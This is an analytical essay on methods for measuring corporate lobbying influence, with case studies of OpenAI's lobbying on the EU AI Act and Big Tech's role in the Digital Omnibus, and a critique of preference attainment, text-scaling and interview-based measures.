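Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that tech companies reduced their safety obligations under the AI Act through years of direct pressure, covert groups and experts they had funded. Emails and minutes can establish that the companies did these things, but showing that this reduced their obligations also requires evidence about why the drafts changed. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a measure of access, the Observatory's finding that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

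### OpenAI and the AI Act

OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act is one of the better documented cases, partly because the exact wording of the company's request is public. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and placed the strictest duties on systems it classed as high-risk. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then drafted their own amendments.

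Two of those drafts worried OpenAI. In May 2022, a French text from the Council of the EU (2022) added rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can perform many tasks. A later version exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to think people might misuse the system. A draft report in Parliament would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text that people could mistake for human writing.

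*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a *TIME* article, draws on documents Perrigo obtained from the Commission. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, the employees were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper.

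In the paper, OpenAI made four main requests:

- to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it
- to delete the amendment on human-like text and rely on the Act's transparency rules instead
- to let providers make safety updates without a new official assessment
- to narrow the high-risk categories in education and employment, so that software that helps someone write a job description would not count.

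Some of these requests had a plausible public benefit. For instance, OpenAI argued that the misuse clause would discourage companies from looking for misuse, because a company that found any could lose its exemption.

Perrigo reports that several of OpenAI's proposals later appeared in the "final text" of the law, but he was describing the position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, before it negotiated with the Council. That position no longer included the amendment on human-like text, and it set a shorter list of duties for providers of foundation models, a new category that OpenAI said it supported.

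The Act as adopted in 2024 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. General-purpose models have their own duties and are not high-risk by default. The transparency rules, not the high-risk list, cover AI-generated text. Education and employment remain on the high-risk list, but the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions. It has no general exemption for safety updates, and the draft clause that OpenAI wanted to rewrite is gone.

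| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted lighter treatment for general-purpose systems | Its white paper | Documented |
| Commission and Council officials received the request | The Commission's files and Perrigo's reporting | Documented |
| The members of Parliament who dropped the amendment on human-like text knew of the request | None published | Missing |
| Officials found OpenAI's arguments persuasive | Later drafts resembled some of its requests | Inferred |
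| Officials changed the text because of OpenAI | No published email, annotated draft or testimony | Missing |
| The adopted Act met several of the requests | A comparison of the texts | Documented |
| The Act would have been stricter without OpenAI | None, and others sought similar changes | Missing |

The third link, from OpenAI's paper to Parliament, is the easiest to overlook. Parliament dropped the amendment, but Perrigo reports that OpenAI had sent its paper to the Commission and the Council. OpenAI may also have lobbied members of Parliament, or officials may have passed its arguments on, but the published documents show neither.

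The case for influence is somewhat better for the exemption from the high-risk list, because OpenAI had sent its request to the Council, which made a similar change. WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) describes an extra layer in the test for high-risk systems in the position the Council adopted in December 2022. According to Herzog's *The Council of the European Union Adopts a General Approach*, this test considered how significant a system's output was for the decision. But the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, had begun revising the Act by July, two months before OpenAI sent its paper. Comparing the Czech drafts from before and after September would show whether the change was already under way.

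### Others who wanted the same thing

Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to place the strictest duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. In October 2022, the U.S. government commented on the Czech draft in an informal diplomatic memo, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's warning that applying the Act's risk-management duties to all providers of general-purpose systems would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

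With so many actors asking for similar changes, officials might have made them even if OpenAI had said nothing. But these actors may not have been acting independently. Gorwa and colleagues describe a leaked Google strategy for the Digital Services Act that included ideas for using the US government to strengthen the company's position. If American companies helped shape the US position on the AI Act, then the memo was partly a product of corporate influence. In that case, OpenAI's contribution could be small even if the industry's was large.

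Industry did not get everything it wanted. Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, complained that the Council's text left important requirements to implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts later.

OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, between its white paper and Parliament's vote. ChatGPT's sudden popularity gave legislators reasons to write separate rules for general-purpose models, regardless of what OpenAI had told them.

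Whether the result was a victory for OpenAI depends on what it is compared with. The 2021 proposal had no duties specific to general-purpose systems, but the adopted Act does. For example, OpenAI says in *EU AI Act*, a guide for customers, that the Act obliges it to publish summaries of the content used to train its models. The company ended up with more duties than in the 2021 proposal but avoided the high-risk classification it had feared in the 2022 drafts, and neither comparison measures its influence.

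### Who talks and what officials release

Interviewers speak mostly to people who are willing and easy to reach. Dür notes that in Brussels these are usually Commission officials, who may prefer a particular account of events. Wei and colleagues had no interviewees from the companies that develop general-purpose models or from the federal agencies that would enforce many of the rules. The absence of private threats from their interviews is therefore weak evidence that companies do not make them, since a threat might be known only to the company that made it and the officials who received it.

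Lobbyists and officials also have opposite reasons to mislead. Lobbyists may claim credit for a change to please clients, while officials may insist that nobody influenced them. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff "did not tell us what good regulation should look like" at the June meeting. This may be true, but it also makes the Commission appear independent. OpenAI said that it had provided its white paper at policymakers' request, which makes the paper sound more like technical advice than lobbying. Even honest witnesses forget things or remember events as neater than they were.

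Written records are less vulnerable to errors of memory than interviews, but officials can redact them before release. Gorwa and colleagues note that officials are most likely to remove the most sensitive passages, which may also be the most interesting. Some exchanges never produce a record, and a request to the Commission will not return what a company sent only to a member of Parliament.

Documents can also take months to become public. OpenAI sent its paper in September 2022, and *TIME* published it nine months later, after Parliament had voted. Until then, news coverage could have described OpenAI's public calls for regulation but not its detailed requests for lighter rules.

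### When several sources trace back to one

Interviews and documents are an imperfect check on news counts because they are not fully independent of journalism. The public often learns of documents from reporters, who decide what to request and which passages to quote. Perrigo obtained the OpenAI papers and asked two digital rights groups, European Digital Rights and Access Now, to assess the white paper. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That is a campaigner's judgement of preference attainment, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about influence.

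Researchers then reuse the same material. Wei and colleagues cite Perrigo's 2023 reporting alongside their interviews, and Gorwa and colleagues rely partly on Politico, Euractiv and Corporate Europe Observatory. Birhane and colleagues cite both studies and Corporate Europe Observatory's documents. The 77% figure passed from a campaign group to an interviewee and then into an academic paper.

Suppose a ministry releases one email in which Tarnwick asks for fewer audits. A newspaper reports it, a campaign group includes it in a dossier, and an expert who has read both tells an interviewer that Tarnwick is influential. A researcher who treats these three sources as separate confirmations counts the same email three times. Recording each claim's original source, as well as where the researcher found it, would prevent this.

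## Methods that start from the policy outcome

Researchers using preference attainment start with the finished law and check whose demands it meets. Process tracing instead starts with a company's demand and follows it towards a law. Dür lists both as ways to measure lobbying influence, along with attributed influence.

Preference attainment doesn't require anyone to have seen the lobbying. If Tarnwick changed the audit bill in an unrecorded phone call, or if ministers softened it because they feared the company would move abroad, the change still appears in the text. Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it.

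### From positions to a score

The basic method has three steps.

1. Collect each actor's position on one specific question, from interviews or from written submissions.
2. Place those positions on a scale, along with the draft and the final text.
3. Measure how far the text moved towards or away from each actor.

On the audit bill, let 0 mean no audits and 100 mean an audit every six months, which is what the audit firms want. The draft requires an audit every year, which the researcher places at 80. Tarnwick wants one every three years, at 20. The final law requires one every two years, at 50. An actor's gain is:

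gain = |draft − position| − |final − position|

For Tarnwick, this is |80 − 20| − |50 − 20| = 60 − 30, a gain of 30. For the audit firms, it is |80 − 100| − |50 − 100| = 20 − 50, a loss of 30.

Now suppose that most governments wanted a two-year interval from the start and would have insisted on it whatever Tarnwick did. The company still gains 30 points, but its influence is zero. To calculate influence, a researcher would have to replace the draft in the formula with the text that would have passed without the company:

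influence = |text without the company − position| − |final − position|

| Text that would have passed without Tarnwick | Tarnwick's gain | Tarnwick's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 30 |
| 65 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | −10 |

In the last row, the company's campaign backfired, perhaps because it annoyed legislators who would otherwise have moved further toward the company's position. The gain is the same in every row because the formula uses only the draft, the final text and the company's position. The gain equals influence only if the draft would have passed unchanged without the company.

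Choosing the scale also involves a judgement. The final law's two-year interval between audits is halfway between the draft's one year and the three years Tarnwick proposed. But if we count audits per decade, the draft requires ten, the final law five and Tarnwick's proposal about three, so the law moved three quarters of the way towards the company's proposal.

Some researchers ignore the draft and measure only how close each actor's position is to the final text. Dür describes one version, paired comparisons, in which the actor closer to the outcome wins each pair, and a researcher then judges whether the win was due to influence. The work grows quickly, since ten actors make 45 pairs and 28 make 378. The method also penalises actors with extreme positions. When its developers applied it to the 1992 negotiations on the UN climate convention, the United States came out well below the EU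 and Japan. Dür suggests this may be because the method rewards closeness to the outcome and ignores how far a country pulled the outcome towards itself.

### When officials draw the scale

Dür and colleagues studied 70 EU proposals and found that business did worse than citizen groups. They held 95 interviews, averaging 70 minutes, with European Commission staff who had worked on the proposals. For each disputed issue, an official put the two most opposed lobby groups at 0 and 100 on a scale, then placed the other groups, the EU institutions and the final law between them. The official also placed the reversion point, the rule that would apply if the EU passed nothing.

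One issue was a limit on the noise of car tyres. Tyre and car manufacturers opposed any tightening, so their position was 0, which was also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres, and their position was 100. The law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official placed this outcome at 75 on the scale.

Dür and colleagues used the same formula as above, but replaced the draft with the reversion point. The manufacturers therefore scored |0 − 0| − |0 − 75| = −75, and the environmental groups scored 75.

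| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Gained more than five points | 39% | 65% |
| Lost more than five points | 44% | 12% |
| Average score where conflict was high | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average score where conflict was low | 9.6 | 15.8 |

After the researchers allowed for other factors, such as the level of conflict and each group's technical knowledge, business still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups. The gap did not depend on whether the business actor was a firm or an association, but it disappeared when conflict between groups was low.

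These results depend heavily on the baseline. The manufacturers in the tyre case already had the rule they wanted, so their best possible score was zero. The same was true of 36% of the business actors in the study. Dür and colleagues got the same findings when they excluded such groups, but a different baseline could still change the results.

The same laws can make either side look like the winner, depending on the starting point used to measure success. On a scale from less regulation to more, the median positions were 0 for the reversion point, 27 for business, 50 for the final law, 70 for the Commission and 100 for citizen groups. An actor gains if the final law is closer to its position than the starting point was. Measured from the reversion point, an actor at the business median gains 4 points and one at the citizen median gains 50. Measured from the Commission's position, the business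 actor gains 20 and the citizen group loses 20. This is only an illustration, because the medians come from many different issues.

The reversion point is the better baseline for asking whether companies are better off than if the EU had done nothing, while the Commission's proposal is better for asking who gained during the negotiations.

Dür and colleagues concede that groups may have succeeded through luck, but argue that if only luck mattered, success would not vary with the type of group. That argument rules out only random luck. By their own account, the Commission has institutional reasons to propose more regulation, and citizen groups often want more regulation too. Citizen groups could therefore be on the winning side repeatedly without having changed any law.

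The officials seem to have remembered the groups' positions fairly accurately. For 251 positions, the researchers compared the officials' placements with what the groups had written to the Commission, and the two agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 on a three-point scale). This check did not cover where the officials placed the final law or the reversion point.

News coverage also affected which proposals the study included. All but six had to have appeared in at least two of five leading newspapers. If business does best on issues that get little public attention, this filter removed many of the cases where it was most likely to succeed. A US project on 98 issues, led by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner, avoided the filter by asking randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. Dür reports that in this project money weakly predicted success and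 business was only slightly more successful than other groups.

In the later book *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen combine data on many proposals with three case studies to argue that business has no more influence than other interests over EU policy. Case studies can provide causal evidence that the scores lack, but three cannot show that the pattern holds across all proposals.

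### When a computer draws the scale

Interviews take a long time, so some researchers use software to estimate positions from texts. Klüver (2009), in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, a conference paper with preliminary results, used the program Wordfish. It assumes that groups with different positions use some words at different rates. The expected number of times that a group uses a word is:

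expected count = exp(text effect + word effect + word weight × group position)

The text effect accounts for document length, and the word effect accounts for some words being common in everyone's writing. The word weight measures how strongly a word separates one side from the other. The program estimates all of these, along with the positions, from word counts alone.

Suppose the word "burden" has a weight of 1, Tarnwick has a position of 1 and a jobseekers' charity has a position of −1. In submissions of equal length, Tarnwick's expected count for the word under the model is e² times the charity's, or about 7.4 times.

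Klüver used Wordfish to place groups' submissions to the Commission's online consultations on the same scale as the Commission's consultation paper and the preamble of its eventual proposal. A group counted as successful if the Commission's text moved towards it. Wordfish gives positions the same average and spread on every issue, so distances cannot be compared across issues. Klüver therefore scored movement in three ways: whether the Commission moved in the group's direction, whether it ended up closer to the group, and by what proportion the distance shrank. The correlations between the three scores were at least 0.82.

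On the first 15 issues, 52.4% of groups that represented a section of society, such as farmers or chemical firms, were successful, compared with 50.0% of groups that promoted a cause, such as environmental protection. Klüver found no significant difference. However, a yes-or-no score for movement sets a low bar for success. If the Commission moves slightly to the right, every group to its right counts as successful, including any that asked for something else or would have been content with the original text.

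The method also needs suitable documents. Klüver could use 59 of 991 proposals from 2000 to 2008. Most of the others had no online consultation, and some had consultations with fixed questionnaires or unpublished responses. Klüver also left out the EU's chemicals law, REACH, because its consultation drew about 6,000 submissions, more than all the other issues together. Influence on the most contested laws could look quite different from influence on the proposals in the study.

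Klüver reports that Wordfish's estimates correlate highly with hand-coding. But word counts can separate texts for reasons unrelated to policy. If engineers wrote half the submissions and lawyers the other half, Wordfish might place the two professions at opposite ends of the scale. It can also miss a disagreement, because "yearly audits are a disproportionate burden" and "yearly audits are not a disproportionate burden" differ by only one word. Klüver had to remove passages in which groups repeated the Commission's questions, because the copied words would have made those groups look closer to the Commission than they were.

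When Dür and colleagues compared their interview data with consultation submissions, they judged the language too nuanced for text scaling and had two people code the positions by hand. Researchers who use text scaling should also have two people code a sample of texts on every issue, because a scale that measures policy positions on farm subsidies may pick up differences in vocabulary when applied to AI.

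### Comparing comments with final rules

US federal agencies produce unusually good material for this method. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, and has to consider them before it issues the final rule. A researcher can therefore read the proposal, each commenter's requests and the final rule, all dated.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, is a well-known study of this kind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews it along with related work. Early studies of comments had found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, affect final rules more than others do.

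Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record that would stand up in court. A researcher who counted how often an agency mentioned Tarnwick's comment would therefore overstate the company's success, and needs to compare the proposed and final texts of the rule instead.

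Comparisons of texts give weaker results when researchers automate them. According to Tran and colleagues, studies that used computers to analyse large volumes of comments found at best weak associations between requests and final rules. Comments may rarely matter, or software may be poor at detecting when a rule has met a request.

Tran and colleagues' own study, from November 2026, concerns AI but does not measure outcomes. They wanted to test the idea of information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and files without usable text. They then used language models to extract the sources commenters cited.

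Businesses cited less than most other organisations. For comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, universities 2.4 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Commenters from every sector cited their own organisation's work, and 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

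That conclusion is reasonable for the route they studied, but it is weak evidence about influence. A company that expects to persuade officials in meetings doesn't need to cite much in its comment, and an agency may follow a comment that cites nothing. Tran and colleagues state that they had no outcome to test, partly because many of the proposals had not led to regulation. Their collection would be a good starting point for such a test, because they included only proposals that had drawn a government response, such as guidance or a report. Researchers could compare each request with that response.

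*Lost in Translation* (2025) examines what governments in the United States, Colombia and Australia did with comments on AI policy. Colombia's government published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The government said citizens' feedback had improved the document, but it kept the draft's structure and content. A US agency mentioned in its report on open-source AI that it had asked for comments, but did not show how they had affected the report. In its document, the Australian government linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI.

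If Colombia's text barely changed, every commenter's gain is close to zero, whatever they asked for. This is fairly strong evidence that the consultation had little effect, but it isn't evidence that companies lacked influence, because any that shaped the draft before it was published would already have got what they wanted.

### Matching texts article by article

The most direct method is to compare a lobbying paper with a legal text and look for the same demands. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, applies this method to the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would loosen several EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the campaign group The Good Lobby's article about the analysis,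 *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight major changes align closely with the positions of large technology companies and their associations.

The quotations in the analysis allow readers to judge how close some of the matches are.

| Proposed change | What industry had asked for | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| End the duty to register AI systems in a high-risk field when the provider judges that they are not high-risk | Dot Europe, a tech association, asked for this. DigitalEurope, another, wanted to abolish all registration and the databases | Full match for Dot Europe, partial for DigitalEurope |
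| Delay part of the AI Act by almost a year and a half | Two associations wanted at least 12 months after the publication of standards or guidance. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act | Same direction, different terms |
| Let organisations refuse requests for personal data that abuse the right of access | Google wanted them to be able to refuse when a reply would take disproportionate effort | Same aim, different test |
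| Loosen the limits on fully automated decisions | Insurers wanted to allow such decisions with safeguards. A tech association complained about overlapping definitions | Closest to the insurers |

This is good evidence that the proposal gave technology companies much of what they wanted. The registration change is the strongest case, because the demand was narrow and the Commission adopted it in full. The quoted evidence is weaker for Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's claim that the proposal would let companies use sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems, as Google had asked. The passage they quote covers only high-risk systems, so a reader would have to look up the rest of the article to check the match.

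The main weakness is that the researchers began with the changes the Commission had made and looked for lobbying papers that had asked for them. This shows what share of the changes companies had asked for, but not what share of companies' demands succeeded. If the same papers contained 80 separate demands, the seven matches would be seven of the eight major changes but less than a tenth of the demands. A measure of preference attainment has to begin with the full list of demands, including those the Commission ignored.

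Others had asked for some of the same things. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl acknowledge that lobbying by insurers seems to have been decisive on automated decisions. They also report that the German government pressed for the limit on access requests, and that Google had sent it a paper on the subject in August 2025. Google may have influenced the Commission through the German government, or the government may already have held that view. Comparing the German government's paper with Google's would show whether the government borrowed Google's wording.

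The analysis also stops at the Commission's proposal. Parliament and national governments can change a proposal, as they did with the AI Act, so a match at this stage may not remain in the final law.

### What the scores leave out

Luck is the best-known problem with preference attainment, but the method also overstates the combined influence of allies. If ten companies all want a three-year audit interval, each gains 30 points when the law moves from 80 to 50. Their gains add up to 300 points, although the law moved only 30. The method understates the influence of rivals, because two campaigns that cancel each other out both score zero.

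Strategic overstatement is a smaller problem for the gain formula than for measures of closeness. Suppose Tarnwick says it wants no audits but would be content with one every three years. Its stated position is 0 and its real one is 20. A final law at 50 is 50 points from the stated position but only 30 from the real one, so a closeness measure understates the company's success. The gain is 30 either way, because both positions lie on the same side of the draft and the final text. Overstatement distorts the gain only when the final text passes the real position. If the final law were at 10, Tarnwick would gain 50 measured from its real position and 70 from its stated one.

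Even an honest company may have more than one position. In its paper on the omnibus, Google asked the EU to delete its cookie consent rule and govern cookies under the GDPR, and suggested wider exemptions as an alternative. The Commission proposed to move part of the rule into the GDPR and add exemptions. Whether Google got all or only part of what it wanted depends on which request the researcher treats as its position.

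Unwritten demands are harder to deal with, because preference attainment can detect the effect of a secret phone call only if the researcher knows what the caller wanted. A company may also act before the draft exists. If Tarnwick persuades the ministry to start at 80 instead of 100, the formula does not count those 20 points. Dür describes a study by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz that measured how far national ministries moved on 15 EU proposals in four countries. On many issues no group contested the ministry's first position, and Dür suggests that ministries may already have taken the groups' likely demands into account.

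Provisions also differ in importance. Dür points out that a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues may still be quite influential if those are the ones it cares about. Suppose Tarnwick wins on the audit interval and loses on nine rules about report format. Its success rate is 10% if every rule counts equally, but 91% if the interval matters 90 times as much to the company as each of the other rules. Researchers can ask companies for such weights, but companies that know the outcome may understate how much they cared about the rules they lost.

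### Designs that reduce these problems

A researcher can account for luck by recording what other powerful actors wanted. If the Council had always wanted 50, much of Tarnwick's gain is probably luck. But if Tarnwick persuaded the Council to adopt that position, subtracting the effect of the Council's position also removes Tarnwick's real influence from the estimate.

Dür and colleagues left the positions of the Council and Parliament out of their main analysis because they assumed that lobbying had helped to form them. When they added both positions as a check, the gap between business and citizen groups fell only from about 20 points to about 19. Dated records would be better still. If the Council's position was already 50 before Tarnwick first contacted any government, the company could have caused it only if governments anticipated its demands.

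Natural experiments come closer to showing what policy would have been without the lobbying. These are events outside the lobbyists' control that give some officials contact with a company and others none. Suppose 40 regional governments are drafting audit rules, Tarnwick has arranged to visit all of them, and a rail strike cancels 20 of the visits. The rules move 18 points towards Tarnwick's position in the regions it visited and 12 points in the others. If the strike hit regions more or less at random, the visits account for about 6 of the 18 points.

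Such events are rare, and they reveal only part of a company's influence. If Tarnwick phoned the regions it could not visit, the 6 points understate the effect of talking to officials. The figure also leaves out anything the company did before the strike, and any deference that governments in all 40 regions show to a large employer.

Combining methods can help in other cases. Dür describes a procedure that compares an actor's view of its own influence, the views of other key participants, and the researcher's analysis of the process. Researchers still need a rule for what to conclude when the three disagree.

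### Three measures of the same organisations

The measures disagree. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compares three of them for organisations active in Swiss energy policy. It draws on a survey of 312 organisations and consultation papers on two major bills, one on energy strategy and one on climate policy.

| Measure | How the researchers obtained it | Distribution | Link with political budget |
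|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived influence | Organisations rated their own influence from 1 to 6 | Average 2.8 | Positive |
| Reputation | They counted how many other organisations named each one as influential | Average 3.2 and maximum 118, with more than half never named | Positive |
| Preference attainment | They compared answers on 44 policy questions with the text that parliament passed | 61% of answers matched | Slightly negative |

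Organisations that rated themselves as influential tended to have a stronger reputation for influence, though the agreement was modest. Reputation and preference attainment showed no common trend. The results for political budgets were largely the same when Oeri and colleagues used only the 182 organisations with data on all three measures. A researcher could conclude that a larger political budget helps influence or slightly hurts it, depending on the measure.

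Oeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the negative link. Wealthy organisations may rely more on public campaigns, which were associated with lower preference attainment in the study. Alternatively, the first drafts of the bills may already have favoured these organisations, so parliament could only make the bills less favourable to them. In that case, they could have had a lot of influence and still scored low on preference attainment.

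The measure of preference attainment also has no baseline. An organisation scored a match if parliament's text agreed with its answer, even if the draft had contained the same provision and nobody had opposed it. Also, 18 of the 44 questions came from the climate bill, which Swiss voters rejected in a 2021 referendum, so an organisation could score matches on provisions that never took effect.

This makes it hard to validate a news-based measure against any one of the three. If the AI companies most often in the news also had the strongest reputation for influence, both measures could be reflecting visibility. Oeri and colleagues warn that reputation may give too much weight to activities that are easy to observe, such as advertising campaigns. In their data, about 13% of the link between an organisation's political budget and its reputation ran through its contributions to print, radio and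 television.

Poor agreement between the news count and preference attainment would be just as hard to interpret. It would fit De Bruycker's finding that taking part in news debates did not predict success in the EU. But it could also occur if the news count were accurate and the companies had been lucky, had faced strong rivals, or had exerted their influence before the draft appeared.

Researchers testing a news count should first decide what it is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure who seems powerful, they could compare it with a survey of companies' reputations, provided the respondents know the companies from more than the newspapers. If it is meant to measure success, they need a set of bills from a legislative database, the successive drafts of each bill and each company's written demands. They could then check whether a company's news coverage helps predict how far the text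 moved towards that company's demands, after accounting for what governments and rival groups wanted.
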